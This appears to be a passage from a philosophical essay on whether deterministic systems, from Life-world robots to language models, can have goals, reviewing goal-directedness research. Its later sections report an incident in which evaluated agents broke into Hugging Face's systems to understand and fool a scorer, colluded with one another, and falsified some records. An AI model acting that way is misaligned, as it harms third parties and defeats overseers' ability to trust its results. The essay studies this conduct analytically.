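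McCarthy doubts that, in practice, radically different ascriptions of belief fit the same machine equally well. On his definition, an ascription specifies which sentences the machine believes in each internal state. It is a good one if the beliefs are mostly consistent, change sensibly with what the machine observes, and make its behaviour look like an effort to reach its goals. He compares finding a good ascription to breaking a cipher. Nobody can prove that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. If radically different ascriptions often fitted equally well, we would notice it with the people we know.

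In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written about an earlier version of the essay, McCarthy suggests that Dennett's justification may be "overly pragmatist". He wants more analysis of how beliefs are physically represented. He also thinks Dennett requires too complete a set of beliefs and goals before ascribing any, and compares this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful.

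Dennett and the realists disagree less if we count predictions about changed conditions. The machine with the endgame table cannot play from a position that the table leaves out, while the one that searches can. Anyone who predicts both from the intentional stance will soon be wrong about the machine with the table, so Dennett can agree, without looking inside, that the searcher has more of a claim to goals. But if two machines behaved identically in every possible situation, he would have no reason to treat them differently, and here the realist's position seems stronger. McCarthy's robots have to predict each other from outside, so predictive success is usually the best evidence they can get that another robot has goals, but having goals is not the same as being predictable in this way.

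If successful prediction were enough to justify ascribing goals, too many things would have them. Dennett mentions an electrician who told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". McCarthy limits such ascriptions by preferring the one with the fewest beliefs that accounts for the behaviour, so stones have none. By that standard an eater has no goals either, because saying that it wants to survive adds nothing to saying that it repairs itself after a glider hits it on a particular path.

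### A robot that believes it is free

If a Life robot ascribes beliefs and goals to others, it can also ascribe them to itself. McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a program that compares its options and picks one must view its own freedom of choice much as a person does. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, develop this idea with a robot that could exist in Conway's Life.

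Blum and Blum's robot has a brain they call a Conscious Turing Machine, in which many processors work at once. At each clock tick, every processor submits a small piece of information to a competition. The winner goes into a tiny short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors. Blum and Blum call thinking conscious when it passes through this memory. The design uses chance, but a pseudo-random generator can replace it, so the robot can work in a deterministic world.

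They separate three things that people tend to run together:

- Free will is "the ability to violate physics", so nothing has it.
- The feeling of free will is the conscious thinking that goes on while the robot works out what its options would lead to.
- The exercise of free will is choosing the option that the robot believes is best, which it can do.

When the robot faces a chess position, it broadcasts questions such as which move to make and what would happen next. It knows that it has several moves, that it can evaluate them, and that its own processing will produce the decision. It does not know which move it will make, because computing that takes time. Blum and Blum conclude that such a robot can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will".

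Whether the robot rightly believes it has free will depends on what free will means. If it means the ability to violate physics, the belief is false. The robot's correct belief must be a different one, perhaps that it has options and will take whichever it judges best. That is close to what McCarthy later called simple deterministic free will, and a robot in a Life world can have it. So the argument works for the second belief, but the claim sounds paradoxical because of the first.

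Whether people hold the second belief is a separate question. According to *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, the philosopher Terence Horgan holds that when you move your arm, you experience yourself, not your mental states, as causing the movement. If he is right about this experience, and it is of a power that no deterministic system could have, then a robot with the same experience would be mistaken. Blum and Blum's definitions cannot settle this, because they define the feeling as a kind of computation.

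### Predicting an agent without copying it

The physicist Seth Lloyd has turned the idea behind McCarthy's disobedient robot into a theorem that any general method for predicting what a decision-maker will decide must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free, since they cannot know what they will decide without going through the decision. Blum and Blum disagree, and attribute the feeling to the robot's recognising that it has choices and must keep computing to select one.

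Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, think that whether a computer can predict a choice before the person makes it has no bearing on whether the choice is free. They imagine John, a cook with thousands of breakfasts in his repertoire, who makes a Canadian omelette on mornings when he remembers his late wife. Physicists scan him and his apartment overnight and lock a computer that simulates them in a safe. When they open the safe, they find that the computer has predicted the right breakfast. They think John should care whether the computer could have got the answer without anything in it that corresponded to his memory of his wife.

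If a prediction could succeed without reproducing John's thoughts, those thoughts would start to seem irrelevant to his choice. If every successful prediction has to reproduce them, then John, understood as that structure of thoughts, is active wherever his choice is worked out, including inside the safe. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood and conjecture that many processes have it.

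The conjecture has turned out to be hard even to state. The first version, that every universal computer simulates every other machine step by step, is false because some machines do pointless work. If a machine calculates a huge prime number and then always outputs nothing, a predictor that recognises the machine can skip the calculation and output nothing. So the conjecture has to be about a large and varied set of machines, and it needs a test for when one machine contains another.

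Krumm and Müller's test was whether a simple procedure could read the state of the simulated machine off the state of the simulating one. The test gives both false positives and false negatives. A machine that only counts would pass as a simulation of John, because a reading procedure can look at the number 500 and calculate what John was doing at step 500, although the procedure is then doing all the simulating. A computer that simulates John step by step but keeps almost all of its copy encrypted would fail, because no simple procedure can read it.

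*Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), the later version of the paper, suggests that the reading procedure should preserve structure, so that similar states of the simulation correspond to similar states of the machine it simulates, but leaves the question open.

Even without a proof, their idea weakens the case of the unlimited calculator. A calculator that updates a Life world cell by cell needs no description of the robots' goals, but it does contain copies of the robots, including whatever inner structure makes them pursue those goals. To avoid containing these copies, it would have to predict the robots' choices by some unrelated method, and nobody knows whether one exists.

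This would not satisfy an incompatibilist who worries about ultimate sources, because John's memory of his wife would still trace back to conditions before his birth. Computational sourcehood also doesn't show that something is an agent, since Krumm and Müller expect many kinds of computation to have it, and most computations have no goals.

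## Attributing goals to language models

McCarthy's robots know the rule of their world but still have to guess what other robots are trying to do. People are in much the same position with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company can inspect every number in its model, but the people who work with the model often explain its behaviour as they would a colleague's, by saying what it was trying to achieve. Dennett's argument seems relevant because it concerns deterministic things, but it is not obvious that language models are deterministic.

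### Are language models deterministic?

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far and a huge set of fixed numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step then picks one, usually with a pseudo-random generator like the one in the chess tournament, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

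In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

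The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

The order of the additions varies with how busy the server is. The server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one has the higher probability. Many engineers thought the order varied because thousands of processor cores work in parallel and finish at unpredictable moments, but when the researchers ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times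 on one chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), engineers have since built the same approach into SGLang, another program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* lists other causes of varying answers besides batch size, including the number and version of the chips. It also warns that in models that reason step by step, a small early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

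The server is deterministic in the sense that the same requests, in the same batches on the same machine, produce the same answers. A single user sees answers vary because the server's input includes other people's requests.

Whether a model's answers are repeatable has little bearing on whether it has goals. Switching to the new arithmetic makes the answers repeatable, and it would be strange if that gave the model a goal or took one away. Similarly, replacing the chess programs' random number generator with a Geiger counter would not have changed what they could do. Repeatability does matter for testing a model, because it allows the kind of experiment we can easily run in Life, where we can delete a guard and run the same grid again. If a model's answers repeat exactly, a researcher can change one word of a prompt and be sure that any difference in the answer comes from that word and not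 from the load on the server.

### "It only executes its program"

People often dismiss talk of a model's goals because it only executes its program, but that doesn't show that it has no goals. Dennett's argument is a good reply to the objection that nothing can pursue a goal if rules and inputs determine its every step. An eater in the Life world survives because it responds to a glider, even though the rule fixes each step of the response. Similarly, a chess program compares moves by executing its program. A second objection is that goals are superfluous because the program already explains everything. However, the stockbroker's order goes through whichever hand he dials with, and an explanation that only traced his exact movements would miss this.

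*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) quotes a passage from *Freedom Evolves* in which Dennett describes a human being as about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If people can have goals even though their parts are mindless, then a language model's mindless parts do not show that it has no goals.

Dennett's argument answers the objection that a deterministic system cannot have goals, but it is not evidence that any language model has them. His premise that some deterministic worlds contain avoiders would be true even if no language model had ever had a goal. A pocket calculator is also deterministic, and his argument is no more evidence that a language model has goals than that a calculator does. Evidence of a goal has to come from the particular model.

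### List's three conditions

List proposes a way to look for such evidence. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, acting in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, sometimes having more than one course of action to choose from. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. An adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker does not.

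For each condition, List asks whether we explain the system better by supposing that it meets the condition. He takes this method from Dennett's intentional stance. But he allows, as realists do, that a good explanation may be only evidence that the system has beliefs, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

To judge whether a language model is an intentional agent, we would compare an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals with one that mentions only the algorithm. The best-known objection to attributing beliefs and goals to a language model is that it is a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. On this view, the model produces text that statistically fits its input and has no stable beliefs, which would explain why it may give different users inconsistent answers.

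List replies with an argument by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Even if training only rewards a model for predicting tokens, it may develop states that work like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with many predictions. A model continuing a description of a journey from Prague to Toronto will do better if its internal states encode where those cities are. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found internal states in language models that reliably encode places and dates. Whether a model has beliefs is therefore largely an empirical matter.

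This is a good answer to the claim that predicting text rules out having beliefs, but it does much less to show that models have goals. An atlas represents the world accurately and has no goals, and a model might likewise use an excellent picture of the world only to continue a text in whatever direction the prompt suggests. Models also give inconsistent answers, and someone still has to check whether anything stable underlies them.

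List extends his argument about people's alternative possibilities to machines. Explaining an agent's behavior by its beliefs and goals assumes that it had options, so if we explain an AI system this way, we have to credit it with options too, even if its algorithm is deterministic.

This condition therefore adds little as a test, since any system that meets the first condition also meets the second. Readers who doubted that the man in London could really have gone to Manchester will have the same doubt about a model. The list of possible next tokens gives probabilities, which should not be counted as the model's options, just as a 30 percent chance of rain does not mean that the sky has a choice.

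Causal control is the condition that researchers can best investigate by experiment. List illustrates it with raising his arm to vote in a committee. His intention is the cause that makes the difference if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention. For an AI system, we would ask whether its actions vary systematically with its goals and its picture of the situation, or whether we can only trace them to low-level details. List adds that developers have a reason to build systems that meet his conditions, because users want explanations they can understand. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that existing systems meet them.

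List does not want to attribute free will to thermostats. He also withholds it from a chess computer, because we could describe the computer equally well as a device that maps each position to the next. McCarthy's definition would include the chess computer. List says that if an AI system is too complex to explain in practice without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have the same reason to view it as an agent as we have with people.

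List's test attributes goals to a model when we need them to explain its behaviour, so the verdict depends partly on our ignorance. If engineers worked out exactly how a model produces its answers, we might no longer need goals to explain them, though the model itself would not have changed. List can reply that only our evidence would have changed. But then complexity alone is not evidence of goals, since the weather is also too complex for us to work out fully, and attributing goals to it doesn't improve our predictions.

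List separates free will in this sense from moral responsibility. He designed his descriptive notion of free will to explain behaviour, and he does not think free will requires consciousness. Moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking, which he says animals arguably lack even though they make choices. So a language model that met all three conditions would not necessarily deserve blame for a harmful answer.

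### How researchers test for goals

A goal attributed to a system can fit everything it has done so far and still be wrong. Some tests measure how well a goal fits observed behaviour, and others change the conditions to see whether the behaviour still serves the goal.

Laurent Orseau and two colleagues developed a test of fit in *Agents and Devices* (2018). *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as calculating the probability that an observed system is an agent pursuing a goal and not "just a device". The calculation gives simpler goals a higher prior probability and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but occasionally acts at random.

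Simplicity matters because anyone can invent a goal to fit a record of behaviour. Suppose a mouse lives in a maze where cheese can appear in a hundred places, and the mouse always heads straight for it. We could describe the mouse as a device with a hundred instructions, one for each place, or as an agent that goes for the cheese. Both descriptions fit, but the second is much shorter. If the cheese could appear in only two places, neither description would be much simpler than the other. Comparing descriptions by length is close to Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real.

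MacDermott and colleagues measure instead how much better we can predict behaviour if we assume a goal. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80 percent of the time. They consider versions of the goal hypothesis for every level of success, from a mouse that always gets the cheese to one that never does, and keep the version that predicts best. They then subtract the score of someone who guesses by tossing a coin. With natural logarithms, the results are:

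```
score = average log-probability, assuming the goal
        − average log-probability, guessing at random

80% towards the cheese:    −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19
100% towards the cheese:    0    − (−0.69) = 0.69
50% towards the cheese:    −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0
```

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted equally well from the cheese's location. A mouse whose movements make no difference to whether it gets the cheese scores zero. In a simulated world with a target beside a cliff, the score fell as the player made more random moves. It also fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target, even though the player still played perfectly, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming.

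Any deterministic system gets the maximum goal-directedness score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. Researchers have to name some outcome beyond the behaviour itself, and they may miss a real goal if they name the wrong one.

A good fit can also be misleading. If the cheese always lies beside a lamp, a mouse that heads for lamps will get a perfect score for seeking cheese. Moving the lamp would show which goal the mouse has, but the score is based only on the original layout. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

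### Changing the conditions

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models make full use of their abilities when someone gives them a goal. A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or it may be able and not make the effort. To separate the two, Everitt and colleagues first measured each ability on its own, then used simulations to estimate how well the model would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully. Their score compares this with the actual result:

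```
                          actual result − random result
goal-directedness = ---------------------------------------
                    result with full abilities − random result
```

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and the model could build one of 18 centimetres by fully using its abilities but builds one of 17. Its score is two thirds. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does as well as it can.

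The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had random error, so the model needed to measure several times. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models tested were those available in spring 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, though the method still applies.

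Some tasks also involved setbacks. In one, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant text from Wikipedia to a fifth of its updates. In another, a tower of 15 blocks kept falling, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the models that scored higher on the main tasks also persisted more with the tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

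Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal very well. A low score therefore shows that the model did not fully pursue the goal of building the tower, but it may still have had another goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both a model's behaviour and what goes on inside it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model small enough to study in detail, find its way to a goal square on a grid with walls, with the whole grid visible to it. On the smallest grids, seven squares across, 97 percent of its moves were optimal, compared with 79 percent on the largest, 15 squares across.

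They then reflected or rotated the grids, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes should not matter to something trying to reach the goal square, and none made a statistically significant difference. When they put a locked door in the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial.

Arghal and colleagues also put a key on grids with no door, where it was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. On a grid with two equally good routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of trials. It reached the goal 71 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games,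 and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

These results give stronger support for attributing to the model the goal of reaching the square than a good fit on one kind of grid would. But assuming that this is its only goal leads to wrong predictions about what it does near a key.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. They trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. So some of the wrong moves may have been sensible steps toward a goal whose position the model had represented slightly inaccurately.

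Some matches will happen by chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues could not reliably change the behaviour by editing the model's internal activity, and edits worked only when they changed every layer of the network at once. List's condition of causal control therefore remains unproved, since finding a map inside a model does not show that the model uses it to choose its moves.

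| Test | What the researchers compare | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | descriptions of a system as an agent and as a device | fit to observed behaviour |
| MacDermott and colleagues | predictions from a goal and random guesses | fit to behaviour in one set of conditions |
| Everitt and colleagues | an ability used alone and within a larger task, with and without setbacks | response to changed conditions |
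| Arghal and colleagues, altered grids | routes before and after a change to the grid | response to changed conditions |
| Arghal and colleagues, probes | moves and a map read from inside the model | fit to the model's own picture of the grid |

### Working out a motive afterwards

Outside the laboratory, people often have to work out a system's goals after it has acted. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built from OpenAI's language models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

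The investigators considered two main motives. The agents might have wanted solutions to the evaluation's tasks, or they might have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass without solving the tasks. The investigators had the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and they used other AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classification found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, so it found both in at least 86. When the AI analysts had to pick one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

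The investigators concluded that the scorer was the more important motive. The agents' beliefs and behavior support this better than the percentages do. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible, so looking for a solution would have made little sense, but learning how to fool the scorer would still have helped them. One agent that coordinated much of the work also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the evaluation. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, as we would expect if it mainly cared about the evaluation.

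The investigators acknowledged that some of their evidence was weak. They had not checked the classifications in detail, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts for either reason. They found that the AI analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records.

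Above all, the investigators could not run the main model again. With more runs, they could have given some agents a working solution and others a full description of the scorer, then seen which kept searching. Instead, they had to choose the account that best fitted a single course of events, with some help from the few moments when an agent's circumstances changed, much as historians usually have to do when explaining people's motives. This method gives reasonable evidence that the agents were trying to pass the evaluation, but weaker evidence for any exact ranking of their motives.

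### Goals that shift with the prompt

A language model may have goals of its own even if a new prompt can give it different ones, though a sceptic may deny this. A change of goal is a problem only when its cause has no bearing on what the system is supposed to be pursuing. If someone tells a model to build a low tower instead of a high one, it should switch, as a taxi driver does when a passenger changes the destination. We would have more reason to doubt that the model had a goal if it ignored the new instruction.

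The useless key is a better example for the sceptic, because it changes the route without changing the task. Another is the finding that a remark about whether the answer matters affects how well a model works, although the same is true of many people. Given such cases, we may be able to say only that a model pursues a certain goal under certain kinds of prompt, and that particular distractions will interfere. If its behaviour changed with every trivial rewording, we could not attribute a goal to it at all.

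In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard object to behavioural tests more generally. According to Arghal and colleagues, they argue that such tests run into trouble when goals are vague or coarse, when the agent is uncertain, or when several agents interact. The Hugging Face case had all of these features. "Pass the evaluation" and "understand the scorer" describe the same behaviour at different levels of detail, and some agents were also helping others to their own detriment. Two careful observers may attribute different goals here without either being mistaken. Some attributions would still be worse than others, because "help Hugging Face" would have predicted the agents' behaviour very badly.

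### Whose harm, and whose goal?

Dennett's avoiders protect themselves. For an eater, that clearly means preserving its seven-cell shape, but it is much less clear what could be harmed in the case of a language model. A mistake in a conversation does not usually change the model's weights. Each run ends whether it succeeds or fails, and in the block-stacking tasks, building a low tower harmed nobody.

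The Hugging Face agents illustrate the difficulty. Some of them took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. The records fit two descriptions of this behavior. We can count each run as an agent, in which case these runs sacrificed themselves, or we can count the whole group as one agent that gave up some of its parts to get something it was after, somewhat as the evoloops dissolve and leave space for others.

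We can attribute a goal to a system without settling what would count as harm to it. Greedy John has a goal even though nothing threatens him. So although the Life patterns can support the claim that deterministic things are able to respond to threats, they are a poor model for a system that is trying to build a tower. The chess programs are a better model because they compare outcomes that matter only within the game. Someone who says that a language model is protecting itself is making a further claim and has to say what the model is protecting and from what.

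It is also unclear what a language model's goal would belong to. List says that free will belongs to the whole choice-making system and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. For a language model, the whole system could be the weights, which can run thousands of conversations at once. It could also be the character that training may have given all those conversations, such as a helpful assistant, or a single conversation with its own prompt. The goal might also belong to the people who designed the model or those who use it.

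Sven Nyholm, a philosopher whom List discusses, argues that machines do not act independently of humans, and that we should think of the two as collaborators, with the humans starting and supervising the work. List replies that a system that needs someone to start it may still be an agent while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is still an animal. This seems right, but it does not settle which of the goals are the machine's.

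We can often find out where a goal comes from by changing one thing at a time. If a goal disappears when we rewrite the prompt, it belongs to that run and the user supplied it. If it survives a wide range of prompts, it probably comes from training. Whether the designers share it is a separate question, which we can ask them. Nobody told GPT-OSS-20B to collect useless keys, and it is hard to see why a designer would have wanted it to. If it were also drawn to them in other games and under other prompts, that would be a tendency of the trained model rather than a goal of the user or the designers.

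The Hugging Face agents are a mixed case. OpenAI gave them tasks to complete, so the aim of passing the evaluation came from its staff. But the instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, and the agents knew they were not supposed to break into another company. The break-in was therefore not the designers' goal, even though the agents did it to do well on the tasks the designers had set. Similarly, a child who cheats in an exam because her parents want good marks gets that goal from them but comes up with the plan to cheat on her own.
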